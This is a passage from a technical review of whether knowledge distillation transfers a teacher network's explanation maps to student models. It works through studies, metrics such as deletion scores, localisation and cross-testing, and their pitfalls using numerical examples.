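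Altered images that Ojha and colleagues designed for an unrelated network fooled the independent and distilled VGG students at nearly equal rates (69% and 71%), so distillation had not simply made the students easier to fool. Distilling a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, into a ResNet-18 also made little difference, with rates of 22–23% for all students.

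In another test, the teacher trained on photographs with altered colours and the students trained only on photographs with normal colours. The independent student gave the same label before and after a colour change 71% of the time, compared with 82% for a student that matched the teacher's probabilities. The figure was 74% for a student that matched a teacher not trained on altered colours, so most of the gain came from the first teacher's insensitivity to colour.

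#### A newer comparison with the teacher's maps

*Distilling Lightweight Domain Experts from Large ML Models by Identifying Relevant Subspaces* compares the teacher's and student's pixel maps directly. It introduces SubDistill, which trains a student to match only the parts of the teacher's internal features that matter for a chosen group of classes. In the main comparison, a ResNet-18 teaches a narrower network roughly five closely related ImageNet classes, the wading birds.

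The students did not train on pixel maps. The study uses layer-wise relevance propagation to explain each prediction with a pixel map, then correlates the two models' maps patch by patch.

The SubDistill student's maps correlated best with the teacher's. In some photographs, it was the only student that still used the bird's head and beak. Students that matched only the teacher's outputs did worse, and the gap widened when the share of training data fell from 80% to 25%. The pattern was the same with other explainers.

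It is hard to tell from this comparison how closely a single student follows the teacher on a single photograph. The displayed maps are averages over three training runs, which can hide differences between individual students. The correlation also pools patches from all photographs. Suppose the teacher's values for two patches of one photograph are 10 and 12, and the student's are 12 and 10. For two patches of another photograph, the teacher's values are 1 and 2, and the student's are 2 and 1. The models order the patches oppositely within each photograph, but the pooled correlation is 0.95 because both give higher values to the first photograph. Computing a correlation for each photograph and then averaging the results avoids this problem.

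The SubDistill student was also more accurate than the student that matched only outputs (93.6% against 90.8% with 80% of the data). As with output agreement, part of its advantage may therefore come from classifying birds better.

### Two scores for what a student has learned

Adhane, Dehshibi and colleagues (2024), in *On Explaining Knowledge Distillation*, propose two scores that start from pixel maps but compare features. They keep the pixels that a map marks as important, replace the others with averages of their neighbours, and feed the altered image back into the network. The features $\hat x$ that a chosen layer then produces are the basis for both scores:

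$$\text{FSS}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathrm{dCor}(\hat x_{s,i},\hat x_{b,i}),\qquad \text{RS}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathrm{dCor}(\hat x_{s,i},g_i)$$

The feature similarity score (FSS) compares the student's features with those of a base model over $k$ batches of images. The relevance score (RS) compares the student's features with $g$, the numerical representations that the language model BERT produces for the true labels. Distance correlation (dCor) is high when images that are far apart in one set of features are also far apart in the other.

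The base model has the student's design but trains without a teacher. The base model is the teacher only when the teacher and student share a design, as in the main experiments with two ResNet-50s. When Adhane and colleagues distil a ResNet-101 into a ResNet-18, the base model is an undistilled ResNet-18. The FSS then measures how much distillation changed the student, and a low value could mean that the student became more like the teacher or less like it.

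Even with the teacher as the base model, a high FSS does not show that the models use the same pixels. If every horse photograph has a watermark and no dog photograph does, features of the watermark separate the images just as features of the horse do. The FSS could then be high even if the two maps share no pixels.

The RS has a similar limitation, because a background that predicts the label counts as much as the animal itself. Adhane and colleagues' photographs of cats and dogs have only two label representations, so BERT adds nothing beyond which photographs share a label. On CIFAR-10, the RS of the last layer was 0.042 for the teacher and 0.059 for a student distilled on its outputs. This is evidence that the student's features follow the labels slightly better than the teacher's do, but it doesn't show that the student agrees with the teacher.

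### Training the student on the teacher's maps

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues make map similarity part of the training. Their explanation-enhanced distillation adds a second term to the usual loss:

$$L=\tau^2\,\mathrm{KL}(p_T\,\|\,p_S)+\lambda\big(1-\cos(E_T,E_S)\big)$$

The first term is the ordinary distillation loss. In the second, $E_T$ and $E_S$ are the teacher's and student's maps for the class that the teacher predicts, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this term. If the cosine similarity between the maps is 0.8 and $\lambda$ is 5, the second term adds 1 to the loss. Grad-CAM produces the maps for standard networks. For B-cos networks, whose design makes each output an exact weighted sum of the input, the maps come from those weights.

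They propose three tests of whether distillation is faithful, by which they mean that the student shares more with the teacher than its accuracy:

- **Agreement.** The student should give the teacher's labels, even after training on few images.
- **The right features.** If the teacher relies on the object and not the background, the student should too, even when its training images do not separate the two.
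- **Interpretability.** The student's explanations should keep the properties of the teacher's.

The first test adds the map term to their ImageNet experiment with a ResNet-34 teacher and ResNet-18 students. The table gives the agreement rates (%):

| Training images | No teacher | Ordinary distillation | With map term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per class | 24.8 | 55.5 | 61.7 |
| 200 per class | 50.2 | 71.9 | 73.2 |
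| All | 76.8 | 81.2 | 81.6 |

The map term helps most when images are scarce, probably because each map shows where the evidence is, which is hard to learn from a few images alone. With all of ImageNet, the gain is only 0.4 points. The map term also helped when the training images were unrelated to the task. A B-cos student that learned from an ImageNet teacher on photographs of scenes matched 22.1% of the teacher's ImageNet labels with the map term and 16.7% without it.

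An earlier method, CAT-KD, also matches maps but shrinks them to 2×2 cells. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues changed it step by step into their own method, with 50 images per class. Using 7×7 maps raised agreement from 34.5% to 37.3%, after they adjusted the weight of the map term for the new size. Matching the teacher's probabilities instead of the true labels, and explaining only the teacher's predicted class, raised it to 59.3%. Switching to Grad-CAM, which sets negative values to zero, made almost no difference (59.2%). Most of the improvement probably came from the teacher's probabilities, since ordinary distillation reaches 55.5% without any maps.

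#### Birds on the wrong background

The second test uses Waterbirds-100, a dataset in which every landbird in the training images appears on land and every waterbird on water. A student can label all of these images correctly from the background alone. The teacher, a ResNet-50, had extra training to make it focus on the bird. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues then tested the students on reversed images, with landbirds on water and waterbirds on land:

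| Student | Accuracy, ordinary (%) | Accuracy, with map term (%) | Agreement, ordinary (%) | Agreement, with map term (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 20.5 | 32.2 | 55.5 | 64.4 |
| EfficientNet | 27.5 | 37.8 | 59.0 | 68.7 |
| MobileNet | 22.3 | 36.0 | 57.0 | 68.2 |
| ShuffleNet | 23.1 | 37.0 | 57.1 | 68.6 |

The teacher was right on only 61.2% of the reversed images. A student that classified every bird correctly would therefore agree with it 61.2% of the time, and one that always classified by the background would agree 38.8%.

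Because there are only two labels, we can also work out from these figures where the agreement changed. The ordinary ConvNeXt student matched the teacher on about 30% of the images that the teacher labelled correctly and 95% of those it got wrong. The student trained with the map term matched it on 47% and 91%. All of the gain came from images the teacher labelled correctly, as we would expect if the student had started to rely more on the bird.

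#### When shifted images change the map

One part of the third test compares maps with boxes drawn by people. Another uses a vision transformer that cuts each image into squares of 16×16 pixels. Shifting the image by a few pixels changes the contents of the squares and therefore the map, which recovers only after a shift of 16 pixels. The convolutional teacher's maps recover every 4 pixels. With the map term, the transformer's maps did too, and its agreement with the teacher rose from 70.1% to 71.8%.

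Parchami-Araghi and colleagues also tried "frozen" maps, which take less compute. They computed the teacher's map once for each training image, then cropped and flipped it along with the image instead of running the teacher again. Frozen maps move exactly with the image, unlike maps the teacher computes afresh. The student, a transformer, learned this property, and its maps became almost completely stable under shifts.

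### When training rewards the score

As with Proto2Proto, a high score is weaker evidence when training optimized for that score. Training may have changed the student's map without changing what the student relies on, as happened with Anders and colleagues' manipulated networks.

On Waterbirds, a student could accidentally match the teacher's Grad-CAM map while still classifying by the background. A cell can depend on pixels outside its own square, so a cell over the bird can also carry information about the water around it. The student's map could therefore move onto the bird while its labels on reversed images still followed the background.

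The reversed images are therefore stronger evidence than the maps. The training set had no images of landbirds over water, so the training objective never rewarded labeling one correctly. A student can do better on these images only by changing how it responds when the bird and background conflict, and a user would want to know how it responds in that case.

The way Parchami-Araghi and colleagues chose their settings limits this evidence. They chose by accuracy on validation images that included reversed ones. For standard networks, they tried eight combinations of settings with the map term and only two without it, so some of the gain may come from having more combinations to choose from. That is unlikely to explain the whole gain, since agreement rose by 9 to 12 points in all four designs.

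The gain may also not be specific to this teacher. Its maps highlight the bird, so the student may have learned from them only where to look, as it could have from outlines drawn by people. To test this, a researcher could train a second student on the maps of a different bird-focused teacher and check whether it agrees with the first teacher as often as the first student does. Stanton and colleagues used the same kind of control for output agreement.

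Studies that train the student on pixel maps can also evaluate it with a different explainer. But two explainers may share a fault, so a better check is to cover the same image region for both models and compare how their outputs change.

*Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (2026) instead uses a student to evaluate a teacher's attribution maps. It feeds the maps into the student's attention and measures how closely the student's translations match the teacher's. With two of the eight explainers, attention weights and Value Zeroing, the match improved by 20–30 points on BLEU, a 100-point scale of overlapping word sequences. However, a map could help the student without being faithful, by revealing the word order of the teacher's translation but not what led the teacher to produce those words.

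### GPEX's maps of what makes two images similar

GPEX, the Gaussian-process surrogate of Akbarnejad and colleagues, produces maps showing which parts of a photograph make it similar to a particular training image, whereas a normal pixel map shows which parts support a class.

In the simplest version, the kernel network turns each image into a grid of vectors and adds them up. If $z_{ij}$ are the vectors of the new photograph and $z'_{kl}$ those of the training image, the similarity is

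$$k(x,x')=\Big(\sum_{i,j} z_{ij}\Big)^{\!\top}\Big(\sum_{k,l} z'_{kl}\Big)=\sum_{i,j}\Big(z_{ij}^\top\sum_{k,l} z'_{kl}\Big)$$

Each term in the outer sum on the right is the contribution of one cell of the new photograph. Suppose the photograph has two cells, with vectors (2, 0) and (0, 1), and the vectors of a training image add up to (2, 1). The cells contribute 4 and 1 to a similarity of 5. For another training image, whose vectors add up to (0, 3), they contribute 0 and 3, so how much a cell matters depends on the training image being compared.

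The actual kernel network also divides the summed vector by its length and then shrinks its negative values. The shrinking factors differ between entries of the vector, so they have to stay inside the sum for the contributions to add up to the similarity, but the published derivation moves them outside it.

The map depends on the training image, so a test image with ten neighbours needs ten maps, and the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 would need 100,000. Akbarnejad and colleagues judged a selection of maps by eye. In photographs of dogs, they found highlights on a red ball, a brick wall and people, and concluded that the network recognises dogs by anything that rarely appears with wolves. In some images of colon tissue, the maps highlighted cell nuclei, which a pathologist would not use to classify those images.

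These suspicions about the teacher are plausible, but the maps come from GPEX's separate kernel network, and GPEX matched the teacher's outputs least closely on dogs and wolves.

#### Scoring them against the teacher

To compare GPEX with a teacher's pixel map, we first need one map per photograph. The surrogate's prediction is a weighted sum of similarities to the stored images, so we can multiply each pair's map by $w_m$, the weight of stored image $m$, and add up the results. The cells of the combined map then sum exactly to the surrogate's score for the class.

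In the example above, suppose the first training image has a weight of 1 and the second has a weight of −0.5. The combined map is (4, 1) − 0.5 × (0, 3) = (4, −0.5), and the surrogate's score is 3.5. The second cell makes the photograph similar to both training images but counts slightly against the class overall, which the two separate maps don't show.

A researcher could compare the combined map with the teacher's map for the same class, using a signed explainer such as HiResCAM, and report the cosine similarity and rank correlation. This would test the surrogate's reasons for its score. To test the separate maps, the researcher could compute the same kind of map from the teacher's feature grid for each pair of images. Agreement would show that the same parts of the images are similar under both models, though the teacher's score might depend on something else.

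Covering regions of the photograph would test the claims about the teacher most directly. If covering the red ball lowers the teacher's probability for "dog" from 0.90 to 0.60, and covering an equally large patch of grass lowers it only to 0.88, the ball affects the teacher's prediction. If covering either one lowers it to 0.88, the highlight on the ball reflects the kernel network and not the teacher. Covering each region in turn gives a list of drops, and their rank correlation with the combined map would score GPEX's explanation of that photograph.

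## Can explanation quality be compared across models?

Comparing maps cell by cell requires the teacher's and surrogate's maps of the same photographs. Many studies instead give each model's explanations a quality score and compare the two scores, which does not measure whether the explanations agree. Suppose the teacher's maps score 0.9 on every photograph of a horse and 0.3 on every photograph of a dog, while the surrogate's score 0.3 on horses and 0.9 on dogs. With equal numbers of horse and dog photographs, both models average 0.6, although their scores differ on every photograph. Even if both models scored 0.6 on every photograph, one could rely on the animal's head and the other on its legs.

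In *Explanation Alignment*, Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan trained three networks in the same way to tell whether a person is smiling. All three were 92–93% accurate, and the most important pixel in their Grad-CAM maps fell on the person's skin in more than 99% of photographs. But that pixel fell on the mouth in 84% of photographs for one network, 39% for another and 0.2% for the third, whose maps usually highlighted the nose. The networks would have seemed to work alike if they had been compared only on how often the pixel fell on skin.

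### Deletion scores

A deletion score tests whether a map is faithful to its own model. The researcher divides the image into $N$ regions, removes them one after another in order of importance, and averages the fall in the model's output $f$:

$$D=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(f(x)-f(x_i)\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is the image without the $i$ regions that the map ranks as most important. If the probability of "horse" starts at 0.9 and drops to 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, the falls from the starting value are 0.4, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.8, and the score is their average, 0.675. A good map ranks the important regions first, so its score is high.

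The highest score a map can reach depends on the model's confidence and robustness. A probability of 0.5 cannot fall by more than 0.5, and if a network still recognises a horse with half the photograph removed, no order of removal can produce a high score.

Some researchers report the average of the remaining output instead, so lower is better. This reverses the effect of confidence. A model that gives "horse" a probability of 0.4 no matter what is removed from the input scores 0.4, which looks better than the 0.5 scored by a model whose probability falls steadily from 1 to 0.

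Suppose model A's map has a deletion score of 0.34 and model B's has 0.50. Model B seems to have the better explanation. But if the possible orders of removal give scores from 0.10 to 0.40 for model A and from 0.30 to 0.80 for model B, we can rescale each score to its model's range:

$$\frac{0.34-0.10}{0.40-0.10}=0.8,\qquad \frac{0.50-0.30}{0.80-0.30}=0.4$$

Model A's map is now clearly ahead, because it comes close to the best possible order for its model.

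Rescaling makes the scores comparable, but they still don't measure whether the two models' explanations agree. In the earlier two-pixel example, each map ranks the right pixel first for its own model, so both get a rescaled score of 1, even though the maps highlight different pixels.

### How a perfect explanation can get a low score

Confidence is not the only thing that sets the range. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, demonstrate this with four small models, each with four inputs that are either present (1) or absent (0). All four models output 1 when every input is present and 0 when none is:

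| Model | Lowest possible score | Highest possible score |
|---|---|---|
| $0.2x_1+0.3x_2+0.1x_3+0.4x_4$ | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| $0.1x_2+0.7x_3+0.2x_4$ | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| $0.7(x_1\text{ or }x_2)+0.3(x_3\text{ or }x_4)$ | 0.325 | 0.60 |
| $0.7(x_1\text{ and }x_2)+0.3(x_3\text{ and }x_4)$ | 0.65 | 0.925 |

The weights of the two linear models are exact explanations. Removing inputs in order of weight gives 0.75 for the first model and 0.90 for the second. These values differ only because the second model relies mostly on one input.

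Removing either $x_1$ or $x_2$ from the "or" model's input changes nothing while the other remains, whereas the "and" model loses most of its output when either is removed. The best possible explanation of the "or" model therefore scores lower than the worst possible explanation of the "and" model. A network that can recognise a horse by either its head or its legs resembles the "or" model, and a student that has learned only the heads would have an unfair advantage over it.

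### What rescaling changes and what it costs

Edin and colleagues tested twelve language models on five text datasets, masking words instead of image regions. On short restaurant and business reviews, the highest possible deletion score averaged about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be excellent for the first and poor for the second. They found eleven studies at leading machine-learning venues that had compared raw deletion scores across models.

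They then ranked the models and the explainers by raw and rescaled scores. These are the Kendall's tau values between the two rankings:

| Dataset | Ranking of models | Ranking of explainers |
|---|---|---|
| Yelp (reviews) | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| SNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| AG-News (news topics) | 0.25 | 0.90 |

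Rescaling changed the ranking of models only moderately on the three review datasets but almost completely on AG-News. When the least important words were removed first, rescaling changed the ranking of models much more on two of the review datasets, with tau values of 0.47 and 0.43. The ranking of explainers changed less in most cases, so raw scores are usually adequate for choosing an explainer for a single model.

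Differences between models also remained after rescaling. The best explainer scored 0.75 on one film-review model and 0.44 on another. Edin and colleagues suspect that the second model combines words in ways that explainers do not account for.

Most of the computation goes into finding the limits. Trying every order of removal is feasible only for very short texts, since 12 words can be removed in 479 million orders. Edin and colleagues build the orders up step by step and keep only the $B$ most promising ones, which takes about $BN^2$ runs of the model for a text of $N$ words. With $B=5$, a 100-word text took about a minute on one A100 graphics processor, and a text of 512 tokens (words or parts of words) took about ten minutes. On AG-News, the limits didn't settle until $B=1000$. For images, the same formula gives about 12,000 runs per photograph on a 7×7 grid and 192,000 on a 14×14 grid,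 even with $B=5$. Scoring individual pixels this way would be impractical.

Image networks differ enough that comparisons between them need some correction. In *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022) looked for the smallest sets of patches that preserve 90% of a network's confidence, then counted how many smaller subsets still preserve at least half of it. A ResNet-50 had about 297 such subsets per image, while Swin-T, a transformer of similar accuracy, had 7,268. The transformer's confidence therefore falls more gradually as patches are removed. Much of the difference came from how the networks normalise their activations. Switching from layer normalisation to batch normalisation, which does not mix channels, removed almost 80% of the subsets in two designs.

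Distillation can have a similar effect. The transformer DeiT-S had 2,408 subsets when trained normally and 468 when distilled from a convolutional teacher. This difference could change its deletion scores even if its maps were equally faithful in both cases.

#### Cheaper corrections

Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025), in *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, also consider raw curves incomparable between models whose probabilities are calibrated differently. They stretch each model's average curve to span the range from 0 to 1 before computing the area under it, which requires no search. This corrects for differences in confidence but not for how widely a model spreads its reliance. The curves of the two linear models above already run from 1 to 0, so their scores would stay at 0.75 and 0.90.

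Random removal can also serve as a reference. *EvalAttAI* (2023) rescales its results so that random removal always equals 1, which lets it compare ordinary, robustly trained and Bayesian networks. The rescaled score shows how much better a map does than chance, but not how close it comes to the best possible removal order. *EvalAttAI* also found that explainers with the best deletion scores could have the worst insertion scores, which are measured by adding the most important regions to an empty or blurred image.

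### Images unlike any in training

Removing a region usually means painting over it, which produces an image unlike any the network trained on. The output may then fall because the image is unfamiliar, not because evidence is missing.

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) reproduces an example in which researchers blanked out parts of a photograph of a flatworm. Whether they removed the most important, least important or random parts, a ResNet-50 gave wrong labels such as "crossword puzzle" and "jigsaw puzzle", because the pattern of blank squares itself influenced the prediction. A small vision transformer kept its original answer or gave another reasonable one.

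The case comes from *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022), which attributes the difference to the models' architectures. A convolutional network slides its filters over a complete rectangle of pixels, so every missing pixel needs a replacement value, whereas a vision transformer can leave patches out.

The choice of replacement matters even within one transformer. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, removed patches from breast MRI scans in four ways and averaged the model's remaining confidence, so lower is better:

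| Method of removal | Random order | Grad-CAM | Gradient attention rollout | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.346 | 0.358 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.342 | 0.383 |
| Lowest brightness in the scan | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.327 | 0.388 |
| Blocking the patch inside the transformer | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.417 |

When the removed patches are blacked out, Grad-CAM beats random removal by only 0.008, and HiResCAM does slightly worse than random. When the transformer ignores the removed patches, Grad-CAM's lead grows to 0.176. The score for random removal ranges from 0.355 to 0.512 depending on the removal method, so changing that method affects the score more than changing the explainer does in any row except the last. The top scorer also switches between Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout, which combines gradients with attention weights, but those differences are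 well within the margins of error. The classifier was only 57% accurate, and it is unknown how far the figures apply to stronger models.

This is a serious problem when the teacher is a convolutional network and the student is a transformer. Black squares may disrupt the teacher's predictions much more than the student's, making almost any order of removal look effective for the teacher. Blocking patches inside the student while painting them black for the teacher would not help, because the test would then differ between the two models.

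Some evaluations of explainers retrain the network on altered images to make them familiar, but that would change the teacher.

### Reliability within a single model

A researcher should check that deletion scores are consistent within a single model before comparing them between models. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues did this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019), using a convolutional network with 86% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They scored four explainers and an edge detector that ignores the network.

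Gradient-times-input came first when the most important pixels were replaced with the average colour, but SHAP came first when random colours were used. The edge detector was among the best when the least important pixels were removed first, so that a small fall was good. Painting over a plain patch of sky removes little information, and an edge detector always rates such patches as unimportant. A high score on this version of the test is therefore not evidence that a map describes the network.

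Tomsett and colleagues also tested whether the explainers rank in the same order from one image to the next. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if the ranking is identical for every image and 0 if it is random. Values below 0.65 often count as unreliable. Their highest value was 0.48, or 0.37 without the edge detector. An explainer's average score is therefore a poor guide to whether it is the best one for a particular image.

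An image that scored well with one explainer also tended to score well with the others, with average rank correlations of 0.47 to 0.67 when the most important pixels were removed first. Tomsett and colleagues count this as a form of reliability. It could also mean that the range of possible scores differs between images, as Edin and colleagues found for texts. Part of the score would then depend on the image rather than on the explainer's map.

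The paper presents its results as an illustration from one network, not a general law, and recommends repeating the checks for each new model. For a teacher and surrogate, that means running the checks on both. If the scores rank explainers consistently for one model but not for the other, a difference between the two models' average scores has no clear meaning.

### Localisation scores when the teacher ignores the boxes

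Localisation scores compare an explanation map with boxes or outlines drawn by people, so they don't require altered images. They are useful for finding models that rely on backgrounds. But a faithful surrogate should match its teacher's score even when that score is poor, and an experiment by Parchami-Araghi and colleagues shows the consequences of overlooking this.

Networks were distilled on PASCAL VOC, a set of photographs with boxes around the objects, and their explanation maps were scored in two ways. Energy-based pointing, a localisation score, is the share of a map's importance that falls inside the box. Box overlap is the Jaccard overlap between the box and the map's highlighted area.

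The pointing and overlap scores can rank two maps in opposite orders. Suppose a box covers ten cells and each map highlights its cells evenly. A map that highlights two cells, both inside the box, scores 1 for pointing and 0.2 for overlap. A map that highlights eight cells inside the box and four outside scores 0.67 for pointing and 8/14, or 0.57, for overlap.

One teacher had extra training to raise its pointing score. These are the results on a scale of 0 to 100:

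| Model | Energy-based pointing | Box overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 75.7 | 21.3 |
| Student without a teacher | 50.0 | 29.0 |
| Student, ordinary distillation | 60.1 | 31.6 |
| Student also trained on the teacher's maps | 71.1 | 24.8 |

The ordinary student has the best maps as measured by box overlap, and the student trained on the teacher's maps scores worse than one trained without a teacher. Yet the student trained on the maps is much closer to the teacher on both measures. It has learned from the teacher to concentrate on a small part of the object, which box overlap penalises.

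With a different teacher, trained to raise box overlap, the order reversed. That teacher scored 49.7 for overlap, the ordinary student 35.7 and the student trained on the teacher's maps 45.7. In both cases the student trained on the maps came closer to its teacher's score, but it scored higher than the ordinary student only when the teacher did too. The gap between a student's score and its teacher's is therefore a better measure of whether explanations carried over than which student scores highest. Even a gap of zero is weak evidence, because it compares two averages.

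### Twelve pairs scored on human outlines

*Transferring Visual Explanations* (Czufarow and Babin, September 2026) found different effects under Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM. It measures how much explanations overlap with human outlines, not with the teacher's maps. Its "mass" is the localisation score for those outlines.

In one experiment, Czufarow and Babin distilled a ResNet-152 into a ResNet-34 under five settings. They varied the temperature and the weight of the teacher's probabilities in the training objective, with the true labels making up the rest:

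| Temperature | Weight of teacher | Accuracy (%) | Grad-CAM mass | Guided Grad-CAM mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No distillation | – | 73.3 | 0.092 | 0.203 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 74.0 | 0.097 | 0.185 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 73.3 | 0.082 | 0.181 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 73.4 | 0.084 | 0.185 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 74.0 | 0.095 | 0.186 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 71.6 | 0.077 | 0.161 |

They conclude that distillation transfers the general location of the highlighted regions in a model's maps more easily than their fine structure, and that the weight matters far more than the temperature. The weight does have the larger effect, but their claim that a tenfold change in temperature hardly matters rests on comparing temperatures of 4 and 10. Between 1 and 10, Grad-CAM mass falls from 6% above the undistilled student's to 8% below it.

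The fall in Guided Grad-CAM mass may come from further training rather than from the teacher. The students started with pretrained weights and then trained for 15 more epochs (passes through the data). No student was trained on the true labels alone for those epochs, so the experiment can't separate the effect of distillation from that of further training.

The other experiment paired three teachers with four students. Grad-CAM mass rose in nine of the twelve pairs, all except those with an EfficientNet-B0 student. Guided Grad-CAM mass fell in seven. The table gives the Guided Grad-CAM mass for each pair, with the teacher's own score in brackets:

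| Student | No distillation | ResNet-152 teacher (0.339) | EfficientNet-B7 teacher (0.045) | ViT-L teacher (0.032) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 0.228 | 0.185 | 0.187 | 0.183 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.045 | 0.060 | 0.059 | 0.060 |
| MobileNetV4 | 0.159 | 0.125 | 0.123 | 0.123 |
| ViT-S | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.084 | 0.032 |

These figures contradict part of the published discussion, which reports that convolutional students consistently lost fine detail and that the transformer student, ViT-S, improved on every measure. EfficientNet-B0, a convolutional student, gained about a third, and ViT-S lost more than half of its mass when its teacher was ViT-L.

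The student's drop in mass from 0.069 to 0.032 may be the best sign of transfer in the study, because the teacher, ViT-L, also has a mass of 0.032. The student's other three localisation scores also ended within 0.001 of the teacher's. Its fine-grained maps now match human outlines much less well, but they may have become more like the teacher's maps. Only a direct comparison of the two sets of maps could show whether they did.

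By contrast, each convolutional student ends up with almost the same mass whichever teacher it had, although the teachers' scores differ by a factor of ten. The content of the teacher's maps therefore probably didn't cause the change in the students' maps.

Even the direction of the Grad-CAM result is uncertain. The undistilled ResNet-34 has a Grad-CAM mass of 0.063 in the twelve-pair experiment and 0.092 in the other, with the same accuracy in both. The distilled version scores 0.083, 32% higher than the first figure and 9% lower than the second.

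#### An earlier warning

Wilfling, Valdenegro-Toro and Zullich (2024), in *Evaluating the Quality of Saliency Maps for Distilled Convolutional Neural Networks*, had already warned that distillation might make saliency maps worse. They distilled a ResNet-50 into a MobileNetV3 with a tenth as many parameters, using 50 ImageNet classes. They trained five students for each of five weights given to the teacher's probabilities, then scored the maps from four variants of Grad-CAM on two measures of faithfulness and two of localisation.

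Among the students, those that never saw the teacher's probabilities tended to have the best explanation scores, although distillation alone produced the most accurate students. The teacher did better than the students on three measures but badly on the fourth, the faithfulness estimate, which correlates a map's values with the changes in output when pixels are removed. Tomsett and colleagues had found that a measure of this kind was especially inconsistent across images, with an alpha of at most 0.18.

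Wilfling and colleagues also trained their students on images with random black patches, to make the deletions in the test more familiar. The teacher was pretrained, so the same deletions may have been less familiar to it. Their experiment, which they call small-scale, covers one pair of networks. It supports caution about the quality of a distilled student's maps, but it doesn't show whether those maps had moved closer to the teacher's.

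### Grid size and architecture

The same explainer can give different maps for two models that rely on the same thing. For a 224×224-pixel photograph, the last convolutional layer of a typical ResNet has a 7×7 grid, so each cell covers 32×32 pixels. A vision transformer such as ViT-B/16 has a 14×14 grid, with cells of 16×16 pixels.

Suppose both models recognise a bird only by its head, which fills one 16×16 square. The transformer's map can highlight that square alone, for a localisation score of 1. The ResNet's map has to highlight a cell four times as large, so its score is 0.25. Comparing the maps directly gives a cosine similarity of 0.5. Averaging the transformer's map down to the ResNet's 7×7 grid raises the cosine similarity to 1, but it can hide real disagreements within a cell.

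Differences in architecture are harder to correct. Bang and colleagues compared maps from 195 ImageNet models with boxes drawn by people. Plain gradients tended to highlight rectangular patches in transformers but formed continuous areas in convolutional networks, and the transformers scored lower. Bang and colleagues conclude that scores from the two kinds of network are not directly comparable. Overlap with the boxes ranged from 0 to 0.2 with plain gradients and from 0.1 to 0.6 with Grad-CAM, so using a different explainer for each model would make the comparison meaningless.

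*Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) suggests that the way convolutional networks downsample between layers makes some pixels count more than others. A student that downsamples differently from its teacher could have a different pattern of bright pixels in its saliency map for this reason alone.

The best explainer for one architecture may also be a poor choice for another. HiResCAM is provably exact for some convolutional networks, but in the MRI transformer of Poolpol and colleagues it did clearly worse than Grad-CAM under three of the four removal methods. Choosing the best explainer for each model would make the individual maps more faithful, but the maps being compared could then come from different explainers as well as different models.

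### When to remove the same regions from both models

Removing the same regions from both models' inputs avoids most of these problems, because it requires neither an explainer nor a common grid. It also makes differences in confidence easier to handle. If removing the head, wing and tail lowers the teacher's output by 0.40, 0.10 and 0.05 and the student's by 0.20, 0.05 and 0.025, the two sets of drops have a correlation of 1. By contrast, if the drops add up when several parts are missing, the teacher's deletion score would be twice the student's, which would wrongly suggest that the teacher's explanation is better.

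The regions can come from a grid, from labelled parts or from one model's map. Jiang and colleagues used maps in what they call cross-testing. They took one network's map of a photograph, revealed the pixels in that order on a blurred copy, and recorded how quickly a second network's confidence recovered. To allow for different levels of confidence, they rescaled the second network's score $s$ to

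$$\frac{s-b}{t-b}$$

where $t$ is its average confidence on the original images and $b$ its average on fully blurred ones. If $t$ is 0.8, $b$ is 0 and the score is 0.6, the result is 0.75.

Maps from older convolutional networks worked well for every other type of network, but maps from ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design, worked much less well for the older networks. Jiang and colleagues infer that the older networks use fewer features, most of which the newer ones also use. Another possible reason is that the older networks, which were trained on less varied images, perform poorly on partly blurred photographs. Either way, a researcher should test the teacher's map on the student and the student's map on the teacher, because a student that learned to use only part of the teacher's evidence could pass one test and fail the other.

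Cross-testing measures whether the highlighted regions are enough for the second model, but not whether they have the same effect on both. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) checks this for models that have the same most important feature, by changing that feature and counting how often both predictions move in the same direction. A watermark that raises the teacher's score for "horse" and lowers the student's would fail this check, even if both maps highlighted it.

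Removing the same part of an image for both models is a fair test only if both can handle the altered images. Jiang and colleagues cite earlier work in which DeiT-S kept 70% accuracy when a random half of each image was removed, while a ResNet-50 fell to 0.1%. Removing that much would mostly measure the robustness of two such models. It is safer to remove one small region at a time, especially if the gap is filled realistically and the effect is compared with that of removing an equally large patch of background.

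## What agreement score is good enough?

Interpreting any agreement score takes a floor, which is the score models get without sharing reasons, and a reference point, such as the score between two copies of the teacher trained from different random starts. For example, an average cosine similarity of 0.70 between the surrogate's pixel maps and the teacher's is close to worthless if the maps of unrelated photographs already have a cosine of 0.68, but it may be very good if the two copies of the teacher reach only 0.72.

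### Floors

The simplest floor is the average agreement between the teacher's map of one photograph and the surrogate's map of another, taken over many such pairs. It includes agreement that comes from the explainer, the usual layout of photographs and the networks' general tendencies. A stricter version pairs different photographs of the same class, so that the floor also includes agreement that comes from the class alone.

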